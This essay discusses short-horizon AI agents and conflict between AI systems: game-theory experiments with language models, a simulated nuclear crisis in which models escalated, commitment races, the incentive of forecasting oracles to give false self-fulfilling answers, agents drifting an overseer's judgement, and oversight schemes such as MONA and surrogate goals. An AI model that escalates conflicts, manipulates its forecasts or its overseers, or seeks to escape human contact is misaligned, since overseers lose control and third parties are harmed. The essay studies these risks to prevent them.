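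Machine-learning researchers have built agents that choose actions partly for their effect on what other agents will learn, a technique called opponent shaping. An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), published by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in 2018, accounted for the other agent's next learning update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to reciprocate cooperation, while ordinary learners ended up defecting.

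Researchers at MIT and elsewhere later developed FURTHER, a method that considers where every agent's behaviour will eventually settle. According to MIT's *A far-sighted approach to machine learning*, one part of the system predicts how other agents will behave and learn, based on their past actions. Another part uses these predictions to steer the other agents towards an outcome that suits its own agent. FURTHER won more often than other methods in simulated sumo matches and in battles between two teams of 25 agents. These games reward beating an opponent, so the results are evidence that foresight gives an agent an advantage over more short-sighted ones. They don't show whether two far-sighted agents would avoid a fight that damaged both.

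### Language models told how long a game will last

Several groups have tested whether language models cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. Most of these experiments change the description of the game in the prompt without changing how far into the future the model cares about outcomes. They can show whether models respond to the prospect of future rounds, but they provide only indirect evidence about a system trained not to care about the future.

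Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the main tournaments, two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model played against 20 simple programs, including some that used tit-for-tat. In the prompt, the researchers gave each model the chance that the match would end after each round and told it to maximise its total score. After each of the first four phases, successful strategies could gain copies and unsuccessful ones could lose them. They varied the chance of ending across three tournaments with the newer models.

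| Chance of ending after each round | Weight of the next round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in the first two tournaments but not in the third, where the next round has a weight below 0.5. Gemini's behaviour fits this prediction well. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had least to gain from cooperating, and the model had died out by the third of the five phases.

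The models also wrote a short reason for each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed a tenth of these. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the length of the match and 82% of those where it didn't. Thinking about the end may have made it defect, or it may have mentioned the end to justify defecting. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and in the third, defectors multiplied, so Gemini met them more often. The models were also small, and newer ones have since replaced them.

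Other experiments suggest that the effect of a longer future on cooperation depends on the model and its partner. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions cooperated more when the game had no fixed end. Smaller models, and models without this tuning, behaved the same whether or not the end was fixed. Even the larger model didn't work backwards from the last round. It seemed to have learned that people cooperate in open-ended games, and to apply this in every round. In *SODE* (2026), encouraging a reasoning model to consider the long run helped it keep cooperating with a generous partner, but cooperation still collapsed against an exploitative one. The same encouragement barely affected an instruction-tuned model.

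A longer expected future doesn't always improve results. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance of another round in a trust game from 70% to 95%. Most models earned the most per round at 92.5%, when they could expect about 13 rounds, and cooperation was also near its highest there. Longer games helped some models and hurt others. *CoopEval* (2026) found that letting agents see a partner's reputation worked better when future rounds were less likely. Standard theory predicts the reverse, because a good reputation is worth less to a player who expects fewer rounds in which to use it.

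Models that differ in how they treat the future may also differ in how they treat the past, so isolating the effect of the future requires holding the past fixed. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 versions of small models with public weights the same invented records of earlier play, and told each model either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. The prospect of more rounds raised cooperation from 44% to 59% in a game about limiting the use of a shared resource, but by only 3 percentage points in a game where players pay to help one another. It made almost no difference on average in a game where players contribute to a common pool.

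In another game, the traveler's dilemma, the prospect of more rounds seems to have made the models less cooperative. Each player claims a sum of money, and the one who claims less receives a bonus at the other's expense. Both do well if they claim the maximum, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. With more rounds expected, the models' claims fell by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

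These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the game's length, because the prompt that promised more rounds also told the models that others would see their actions and that they should maximise long-run points. The models also weren't purely selfish, since they contributed 74% of the time in the common-pool game even when they knew it was the last round and that contributing would lose them points.

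The amount of history models could see had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds, showing them either the last two rounds or the last 40. Across six games, the longer record reduced cooperation by about 8 percentage points in models trained on examples of good answers and 11 points in models then trained further on preferences or rewards. The drop was only about 1 point in the original models. The researchers suggest that a model may stop cooperating after a defection, which gives its partner a reason to stop too, until neither will resume. A model needs some memory of the other player's moves to retaliate, but a long memory can also keep it responding to old defections.

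A model's behaviour in a repeated game can be hard to interpret or predict if the model isn't told how long the game will last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had models play 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without telling them the number of rounds. The models cooperated 89–95% of the time. The paper's first version compared this with what players should do if they know which round is the last. A later version corrected this mistake, because cooperation can be sensible when players don't know when the game will end.

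*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to testing myopia itself. Researchers prompted agents either to act myopically or to maximise their total over many rounds. Under the long-term prompts, the agents recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly. When the prompt gave no horizon, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the game unstable. A prompt isn't the same as a trained motive, but the result suggests that leaving an agent's horizon unspecified could itself be a risk.

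### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

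GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 is a nuclear warning, 450 is the use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 is full nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median score of 175, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it won six of eight games. It used battlefield nuclear weapons or went further in every game with a deadline. It reached full nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action and a simulated accident escalated it.

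An agent that is losing near the end of a training episode, and gives no weight to anything afterwards, has little reason to avoid a desperate gamble. Suppose it will score 0 if it accepts defeat, while escalating gives it a 10% chance of a victory worth 1 and a 90% chance of a war that destroys both countries the following week. Escalating is worth 0.1 to this agent, because the war would happen after the episode ends. A deadline in a game resembles the end of an episode. Half of Payne's games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline, and in some of them a model facing defeat turned to nuclear weapons.

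The experiment can't establish that the deadlines caused this. Payne built them into particular scenarios, some of which involved regime survival or fear of a first strike. Those conditions could encourage escalation on their own. The other models also responded differently. Claude's median was around 850 with or without a deadline, so having no deadline did not make it peaceful. No model chose even a minor concession in any game, although eight of the available actions were concessions.

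Some of Claude's most aggressive play came in games with no deadline, about a rising power and a declining one. In all of these games, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance of power shifted, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. But the models had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line when explaining its moves. The models may have followed the hint without weighing the future. Researchers could test this better by leaving out the hint and running the same crisis with and without a deadline. They could also tell some of the models that their final score would depend on the state of their country a year after the crisis.

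## What must be foreseen to avoid a catastrophic conflict?

How far into the future an agent's concerns extend doesn't determine whether it can predict a war. To avoid one, somebody has to make the right forecast early enough to act on it, and what they have to forecast depends on why the parties would fight.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when fighting destroys things that both sides want. In the earlier dispute over a resource worth 100, each AI system expected 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. An explanation of a war between them has to identify what keeps them from reaching such a deal. The lack of anyone to stop them from fighting isn't enough, because they could still agree to divide the resource. Fearon found two convincing answers: states hide or misrepresent what they know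 about their own strength and resolve, and they can't always commit to keeping a deal.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's post in the 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, extends this analysis to AI systems. It adds two more causes, preferences that make conflict attractive and incompatible demands. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, the four causes together cover every way agents that maximise expected value could end up fighting.

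### Hidden strength

Suppose A makes B a final offer for a share of the resource, and a fight still costs each side 20. There is a 70% chance that B is weak and would win half the time, and a 30% chance that it is strong and would win 80% of the time. A weak B expects 30 from fighting and a strong B expects 60. If A offers 60, B accepts either way and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, it keeps 70 when B is weak, but a strong B fights and A expects 20 − 20 = 0. The low offer is worth 0.7 × 70 = 49 to A on average, which is more than 40, so A makes it and accepts a 30% chance of war.

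B can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 60 instead of 30. It could offer proof, but the proof might reveal a secret weapon that A could then learn to counter. Fearon's historical examples include the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and Fearon cites a historian who suspects that Japanese secrecy contributed to this. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of its strength.

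Before making the offer, A has to predict how strong B is and how willing it is to fight. Someone also needs to have set up a safe way for B to prove its strength. If proving strength were easy and revealed nothing else, the strongest parties would do it, and A would assume that anyone who stayed silent was weaker. The next strongest would then have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on down to the weakest.

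When offering proof would expose a weakness, Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. For example, they could report that B has an 80% chance of winning but not describe its weapon, and the two sides could then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds. But each side would have to trust that the other's copy was genuine, and that trust is probably much harder to establish once a crisis has begun.

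In a conflict between people and AI systems, people may be the side that knows too little about the other. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that failures of information are especially likely between the two because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems' internal workings are hard to interpret, and people and AI systems analyse information differently. If so, much of the necessary foresight would have to come from whoever tests a system before its release.

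### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight, as in the earlier preventive-war calculation. An advantage to striking first can also cause a war, even if neither side's power changes over time. Suppose whichever system attacks first has an 80% chance of winning the resource. Attacking first is worth 80 − 20 = 60, so each side needs at least 60 to leave the other alone. Together they need 120, but there is only 100 to divide. Both would gain if neither could attack, but neither can trust the other to hold back. If striking first gave a 65% chance of winning, it would be worth only 45, and an even split, which gives each side 50, would prevent the war.

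Similarly, suppose two countries both claim an indivisible holy site. They could draw lots, which would give each an expected 50, compared with 30 from fighting. But once they have drawn, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result and 30 by fighting. The lottery works only if the loser would face a penalty of at least 30 for breaking the agreement. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a less convincing explanation for war, since states can usually compensate each other or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems.

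*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to states racing to build advanced AI. It concludes that both, and commitment problems in particular, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state has built it. For example, one state might expect its rival to gain a decisive military advantage in two years. The rival could promise not to use that advantage, but no court could enforce the promise.

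The two sides have to forecast a shift in power early, because a binding agreement takes time to build. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If this takes 18 months and the balance of power will shift in 12, the two sides should have started six months ago. The rising side also has the most reason to sign while it is still weaker, so it needs to foresee both its own rise and its rival's fear of it. Engineers choosing between weapon designs may need to look even further ahead, because the design affects how much either side would gain by striking first.

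### Demands that don't fit together

Suppose each system can commit to demanding 70 of the 100 or stay flexible. Two flexible systems split evenly, and a flexible one accepts 30 from one that has committed to 70. If both commit, they fight a more destructive war that leaves each with 10. Each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will commit. Committing is then worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46, and staying flexible is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. So both commit and end up with 10. Each reasoned soundly from what it believed, but underestimated how likely the other was to reason the same way.

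Conflict can break out even when neither side's demands are greedy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One thinks a fair deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

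These standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 servers and get nothing without a deal. A can use all of them, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives 50 to each, because that maximizes the product of the numbers they can use (50 × 50). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, their demands add up to 117 servers, so they reach no deal and both get nothing.

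To avoid this, each party would have to predict the other's standard of fairness before committing to its own, possibly before the other even exists. Nobody can rely on such a forecast. An agent can more realistically foresee that it might be wrong, and leave itself able to back out. Clifton suggests conditional commitments, in which two parties whose demands conflict agree to try another bargaining procedure, and then another if their choices of procedure also conflict.

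### Preferences that make fighting attractive

A spiteful agent values its rival's losses. In the original dispute over 100, suppose each system counts every 1 its rival gets as a loss of 0.5 to itself. Neither will accept less than about 43, so the range of possible deals narrows from 30–70 to 43–57. A small mistake can then eliminate that range. If both systems wrongly believe they have a 60% chance of winning, two ordinary systems each need at least 40 and can still agree, but two spiteful systems fight because each needs about 53 and there is only 100 to divide.

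A short horizon of concern can narrow the range in much the same way. If the winner collects the resource immediately but the damage comes after both agents stop caring, each values fighting at 50 instead of 30. They will then both accept only an even division, and if both are slightly overconfident, no division will satisfy them both. A correct forecast of the damage would help only if someone who cares about the damage saw it and could stop the agents.

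It is the developer who needs to foresee spite, before training begins. If the developer keeps whichever agent scores highest relative to its opponents, an agent that loses 1 point to make its opponent lose 3 improves its relative score by 2. Evolutionary theorists have proposed that similar pressures can produce spite in animals.

Clifton and colleagues think a developer could prevent this without predicting exactly which goal a model will learn. Competitive selection favours harming the opponent under many goals, so removing the competition could help with all of them. The change has to come early, before a model with its own goals starts behaving well in training just to protect them. Removing competition also matters only if spite towards training opponents would extend to others, which seems more likely if the model has trained against many opponents in different settings.

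### Systems that can fight before they can foresee

Much of the optimism that AI systems could avoid conflict with each other depends on abilities that people lack, such as inspecting a copy of a rival or building a successor bound by a treaty. Clifton warns that these abilities may arrive too late. If several AI systems become more capable fairly gradually, the early ones might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a successor, examine a rival's internal workings, or reflect on their own reasoning well enough to anticipate future conflicts. Such systems may not be much better than people at avoiding war.

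Training with a short time limit could make this order more likely. An attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails within minutes or days, so training can easily improve an agent's hacking. But a forecast that the break-in will lead a foreign government to retaliate might take a year to check. A system trained this way could be very good at attacking and still give plausible but unreliable answers about the longer-term results, like Requiem in Arun's story. The Hugging Face incident suggests that agents can already attack, but it is little evidence of how well they can foresee a rival's response.

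A system with the right abilities may not use them in time. Making itself transparent to its rivals could be slow and difficult, and a rival that skipped this work might gain a decisive lead. Partial improvement could also make things worse. If AI systems become better at making credible threats but not much better at resolving disputes, they may threaten one another more often, and Clifton thinks total losses from conflict could rise.

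### Conflicts the overseer would have rejected

Alignment alone might not prevent a catastrophic war, even though hardly anyone wants one. Two AI systems that faithfully serve rival governments could still misjudge each other's strength or make incompatible demands. Clifton and colleagues call a conflict "unendorsed" if the overseer, when releasing the system, would have rejected the conflict after careful thought. For a well-intentioned system to start such a conflict, it must either lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants in a dispute, and consulting the overseer must also fail to prevent the conflict.

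The misunderstanding may come from the overseer's own behaviour. People in negotiations often assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them, even when both could gain. A system that learns from such negotiations might conclude that its overseer prefers hard bargaining, even though the overseer would regret that approach on reflection.

Clifton and colleagues describe several situations in which an AI system would fail to prevent a catastrophic conflict by asking its overseer before taking an irreversible step. The important decision may have come years earlier, when developers chose a design that can't prove its intentions to anyone. A transparent design would have been better, but nobody considered war when making the choice. On the eve of a war, the system could ask its overseer whether to attack, but the overseer might have only bad options left.

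The overseer's judgement may also have changed. Suppose a system advises a minister every day for two years and, without intending to mislead, gradually convinces her that the rival state can't be trusted. When it asks for permission to attack, she agrees. The request would have horrified her when she first approved the system, but asking her now won't reveal this. In a third situation, a catastrophe has killed the overseers or left them unable to intervene, and the system keeps acting on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

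Consultation takes time as well, and the four-minute flash war leaves very little. The system also has to recognise which steps to ask about. Under MONA, an overseer judges every step, but both the system and the overseer may see a firm demand in a routine negotiation as good bargaining, even if it rules out the only settlement the other side would accept.

One objection is that people should leave these problems to well-aligned AI assistants, which could probably research them much faster. Clifton and colleagues recommend postponing questions that aren't urgent for this reason. But preventing early systems from making disastrous commitments is urgent, because one of them may do so before good assistants exist.

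### The rush to commit first

In the cases so far, more foresight would mostly have helped. But Kokotajlo worries that agents who foresee bargaining may rush to make binding commitments before they understand what they are doing.

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. In the 100-unit example, the first to commit visibly to demanding 70 gets 70, provided the other is still flexible.

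The argument applies to agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Each has an incentive to commit before learning what the others have committed to, because it would adapt to whatever it learned. They would be better off if they all took time to think, but each loses bargaining power by thinking longer than its rivals.

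An agent that can predict another's commitment in detail may adapt to it long before they meet, so the commitment that comes "first" doesn't have to be the one made earlier. An agent might even respond to a superintelligence in the distant future, or one too far away to ever communicate with, because it has worked out what such a being would demand. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this matters, but it means that working out what a powerful rival wants could make an agent easier to exploit. Clifton and colleagues therefore suggest that early AI systems might need to avoid thinking about some subjects altogether, including distant superintelligences.

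People make threats fairly rarely, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make them more often. People find it hard to make lifelong commitments, whereas an AI system might make one by changing its code. Others could then inspect the code and believe the threat. A very powerful system would also have less to fear from retaliation, and might not care much about its reputation if it expected to meet few equals.

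An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to join the race, because it wouldn't give up time to think today to gain bargaining power later. This is one of the better arguments for myopia in situations with several agents. But the agent might still make a damaging commitment if doing so earned reward now, and a far-sighted rival could commit first and take advantage of the myopic agent's flexibility.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

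In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that commitment races happen only if agents respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another person have to divide $10, and both get nothing if he refuses the other person's demand. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person commits to demanding $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, or slightly below 5/9 if the demand were $9. Either demand would earn the other person slightly less than $5 on average, so committing early gains nothing. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find some general version of this rule.

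Yudkowsky's rule removes the incentive to make excessive demands, but it relies on a shared idea of what is excessive. In the server example, A believes that 67 servers is its fair share, while B believes that 50 is. Under the rule, B would accept A's demand slightly less than 75% of the time. More than a quarter of such negotiations would fail, even though neither side was trying to exploit the other. That failure rate might be tolerable for a deal over servers, but not if failure meant war.

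Other commenters doubted that intelligence would lead every agent to the same rule. One pointed out that a rival could reason as Yudkowsky did and commit to punishing anyone whose standard of fairness differed from its own. Each side would be trying to shape the other's incentives, and it isn't obvious which should give way. Another commenter had worked on the problem since 2009 without much progress and wasn't sure that a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no general solution, only an idea of the properties a solution should have.

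Some commenters proposed that agents avoid information that makes them vulnerable. In Chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so the other driver has less reason to do it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, similarly proposed that superintelligences could refrain from simulating one another until they had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now makes the weaker claim that its method might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

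Kokotajlo was less pessimistic than the post might suggest. He agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, and he expected AGIs to coordinate better than people do. Bullying also becomes less attractive if many agents are known to resist it. He still considered the problem a high priority, because developers might build systems on standard theories of rational choice, under which an agent gives the best response to whatever others have done. A system might also get caught in a race while still immature.

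The case for keeping early systems away from some kinds of strategic reasoning doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligences. Even if Yudkowsky is right about them, an early system could understand enough game theory to see the advantage of committing first but not enough to see why it should wait. It would then commit before becoming wise enough not to.

### Which forecasts help

In general, forecasts of how destructive a conflict would be, or of how an agent's own estimates could be wrong, give the agent reasons to settle. Forecasts of when a rival will give in are more dangerous, especially if the agent can bind itself to a demand before the rival does. For example, if two drivers are heading toward each other, knowing that a crash would kill them both makes each more careful, but a driver who knows the other will swerve is tempted to keep going.

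The effect of foreseeing a shift in power depends on who acts on the forecast. A declining state that sees the shift coming may attack, so even a correct forecast makes war more likely. If the rising state or a mediator sees it first, they may have time to build an agreement that the rising state can't abandon once it is stronger. Keeping the forecast from everyone would remove the motive for a preventive attack only until the shift became obvious, and by then it might be too late for an agreement.

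## Can one system be short-sighted enough and far-sighted enough?

Suppose a developer could set only one horizon for an agent, limiting both what it cares about and what it can forecast. The horizon would have to end before a scheme could pay off, so that the agent has no motive to scheme, but be long enough for the agent to see a conflict coming while someone could still prevent it. If the quickest worthwhile scheme pays off after six weeks and preventing a war takes ten weeks' warning, no single horizon can meet both requirements. If the quickest worthwhile scheme takes six months, a twelve-week horizon would meet both.

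But an agent can predict further ahead than it cares about, as in the button example, so a developer could aim for an agent that cares only about this week but can forecast the next year. This removes the contradiction but leaves a practical problem, because a forecast can help prevent a conflict only if it reaches someone who cares about the outcome and can still change it.

The trade-off comes from combining research on myopic agents with research on conflict between AI systems. Clifton warns of a similar danger, that AI systems could become able to fight before they can foresee the consequences, but attributes it to the order in which their abilities develop rather than to short planning horizons.

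### Ten weeks between two firms

An invented case makes it easier to compare possible solutions. Two rival delivery firms, Harrow and Linden, each use an AI agent to defend their computers. Each agent gets a score every Friday for how well it protected its firm that week, and gives no weight to later weeks.

In week one, a faulty price-checking program at Linden floods Harrow's website with requests, and Harrow's agent blocks Linden's addresses. Linden's agent gets around the block by renting other servers. Harrow's agent then hides tracking code in files it expects Linden to copy. Linden's agent finds the code and installs monitoring software inside Harrow's network to get earlier warning next time. By week eight, each agent is preparing a program that will automatically disable the other firm's machines if an attack begins.

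In week ten, Linden's program mistakes a routine software update at Harrow for an attack and responds. Harrow's program responds in turn, and within a minute both firms have lost their records. Two hospitals that depend on the same suppliers lose theirs too. The damage falls in the current week, so both agents now have a reason to stop the exchange, but it has already ended.

Suppose each agent takes one such step in each of the first nine weeks. A step gains the agent's own firm 2 that week, but it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an exchange in week ten in which each firm loses 100. Each step therefore adds 5 to each firm's expected loss, and an agent that took week ten into account wouldn't take it. The two myopic agents take 18 steps between them and make the exchange 90% likely. Each firm gains 18 from its agent's steps but has an expected loss of 90 from the exchange, for an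 expected net loss of 72.

### Letting the overseer look ahead

MONA did well in three small settings. Under this method, an overseer at Harrow would score each step immediately, based on its likely later effects. If the overseer correctly puts the later harm at 5, the step scores 2 − 5 = −3, and the agent learns to avoid it without optimizing for outcomes in week ten. If the overseer wrongly thinks the step adds only 1 percentage point to the risk, the step scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent learns to take it.

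The overseer could easily make this mistake, because blocking a suspicious address and looking for the source of an intrusion are both normal practice. Harrow's overseer also sees only Harrow's side of the dispute. The arrangement gives up little of the safety of a short horizon, but it adds only as much foresight as the overseer has.

Harrow's agent might be better than its overseer at predicting Linden's response, so developers could ask it to attach a warning to any step it considers dangerous. But to reward accurate warnings, they have to find out which ones came true. If they wait until week ten to reward a warning from week three, they train the agent on results seven weeks away. They would also reward anything the agent did to make the warning come true. If the overseer instead scores the warning immediately, the agent learns to write warnings the overseer finds convincing, much as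 Requiem learned to write convincing election forecasts. An overseer who believes Linden is harmless would mark down a correct warning.

Developers could partly avoid this problem by training the agent on old disputes. The agent would see the records up to week three and forecast week ten. The developers already know what happened, so they could score the forecast at once, and nothing the agent writes could change the outcome. But a language model may have already read about the result, and few past disputes were between two AI agents.

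### A forecaster that only answers questions

Harrow could instead keep its defence agent myopic and buy a separate oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Harrow's directors could ask the oracle each week how likely a destructive exchange with Linden is, and restrain the defence agent if the answer worries them.

An optimistic argument for this arrangement is that if governments had honest and very capable AI advisers, the advisers would tell all leaders what they would lose in a war, including their own lives. Leaders would then have a strong reason to agree on limits. This advice should help when the parties underestimate the damage, but it helps less when each side already knows the damage and can't trust the other to keep a deal.

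A forecaster can also affect events just by answering. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, training an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson, who have studied how to score such oracles, treat this as a special case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

Suppose both firms read the forecast and prepare more aggressively the more likely it makes an exchange seem. The true chance of an exchange rises steadily from 10% when the forecast is 0% to 90% when the forecast is 100%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once the firms have read it. Suppose also that developers penalise the forecaster by the square of the difference between its forecast and what happens, counting an exchange as 1 and no exchange as 0. The average penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%,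 but only 0.1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%, because those forecasts make the result easier to guess.

A forecaster that minimises its penalty would therefore give one of the two extreme answers, although neither is accurate. The penalty gives it no reason to prefer the answer that leaves a 10% chance of disaster over the one that leaves a 90% chance.

Asking about alternatives creates another problem. Suppose Harrow asks what will happen if it holds back and what will happen if it escalates, and the true chances of an exchange are 50% and 90%. Honest forecasts would receive an average penalty of 0.25 if Harrow holds back and 0.09 if it escalates. The forecaster does better if Harrow escalates, so it has an incentive to claim that holding back carries a 95% chance of an exchange. Harrow then escalates, so nobody tests the false forecast.

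Some researchers expect an oracle to be myopic by default, because training scores each answer separately and gives it no reason to influence later questions. Others reply that nothing in training specifically pushes towards myopia, and that nobody has a reliable test for it. But even an oracle that cares about only one answer has the incentives just described. Its score for that answer depends on what happens in week ten, so its concern extends as far ahead as the forecast does.

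One proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, is to train the forecaster only on sealed forecasts, which nobody reads until the event is over. The forecaster can't earn reward by influencing people who haven't seen its forecast. But nobody can use a sealed forecast as a warning, so if developers seal one forecast in ten at random, they will get no warning of about a tenth of the conflicts. They could seal only forecasts on unimportant questions, but then they would have to hope that what the forecaster learns carries over to wars. A very capable forecaster might also work out that its unsealed forecasts can be self-fulfilling, even though training never rewarded it for making such forecasts.

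A forecaster can be fairly accurate and still give warnings that a firm would ignore. Suppose 5 out of every 1,000 disputes like this one end in a destructive exchange, and the forecaster gives a warning in 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 disputes, it will give about 54 warnings, and fewer than five will be correct. A firm that heeds a warning avoids an average loss of about 8 (8.3% of 100) but gives up steps worth 18. Ignoring the warning would be reasonable for the firm, though not for the hospitals. A good average record on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a forecaster could prevent rare disasters.

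### Safeguards fixed in advance

Designers can also limit the damage from a conflict that nobody has forecast. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering caused by AI, argues for planning ahead because AI systems may face fast-moving competition that leaves little time to work out how to cooperate. Two of its researchers, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann, developed the idea of a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent's owners value. The group's example is preventing a harmless button from being pressed.

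Suppose Harrow's agent threatens to erase Linden's records unless Linden pays 30. Linden pays 70% of the time. Otherwise Harrow carries out the threat, which costs Linden 100 and Harrow 20. On average, Linden loses 51 and Harrow gains 15. Now suppose Linden's designers have made its agent respond to threats against a worthless archive exactly as it responds to threats against the records. They guard the archive almost as heavily as the records, so deleting it costs Harrow 19. Linden still pays 70% of the time but loses nothing of value when Harrow carries out the threat, so its average loss falls to 21. Harrow's average gain rises to 15.3, which gives it a slight reason to threaten the archive instead of the records.

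The archive shouldn't be too easy to attack. If Harrow lost only 1 by deleting it, Harrow would gain 20.7 on average from the threat and would have a stronger reason to make such threats.

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set out in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Usually, it makes conflict less harmful while the agents bargain as if the harm had not changed. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. In the earlier dispute over 100 servers, A could keep insisting on 67 and B on 50, and both could still gain from a less destructive fight.

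An agent can also see that the change would help without estimating how likely a conflict is, which makes the approach attractive for myopic agents. Harrow's designers only need to recognise that some conflict might happen, without having to predict week ten.

A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, called a renegotiation program. An agent with this program bargains as usual. If a conflict begins and the other agent also has one, each proposes a less destructive alternative, and they switch to it if the proposals match. In one example, two agents make incompatible demands about the values of a successor they are building, and one would respond by triggering a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, both still try to seize control, but neither uses the device.

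Suppose Harrow and Linden both install programs that freeze the other firm's machines instead of erasing its records, reducing the loss from 100 to 10. The defence agents still take their 18 steps, and an exchange is still 90% likely. But each firm's expected result is now 18 − 9 = 9 instead of −72.

Making conflict less destructive can encourage it. With a loss of 10, each step has an expected loss of only 0.5 and a gain of 2, so a far-sighted agent that used to hold back would start escalating. According to the research agenda, which discusses this danger, parties can be expected to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. The danger is smaller for myopic agents, since they ignored the loss from the exchange anyway.

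But a myopic agent has no reason to install the safeguard in week one, and if the safeguard slows its work, the agent has a reason to remove it. Designers therefore have to install the safeguard themselves and keep it out of the agent's reach. They may also have to do this early, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

Ordinary safety rules might prevent an agent from adopting a surrogate goal later. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the surviving system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The research agenda suggests allowing surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and predicts that this would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because a system that wanted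 to change its values would gain from being out of contact with people, or from persuading itself that it was.

The support for this is still mostly theoretical. The 2022 framework requires agents that can see how each other work. Agents might also prefer different improvements, and researchers have found conditions under which they would choose the same one, but aren't sure how often those conditions would hold. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this certain enough to make work on it unnecessary. It has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of explanation.

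### Asking before anything irreversible

A developer could require the agent to ask a person before taking any irreversible action and let it act on its own otherwise. The agent would stay myopic, and the person would supply foresight when it mattered most.

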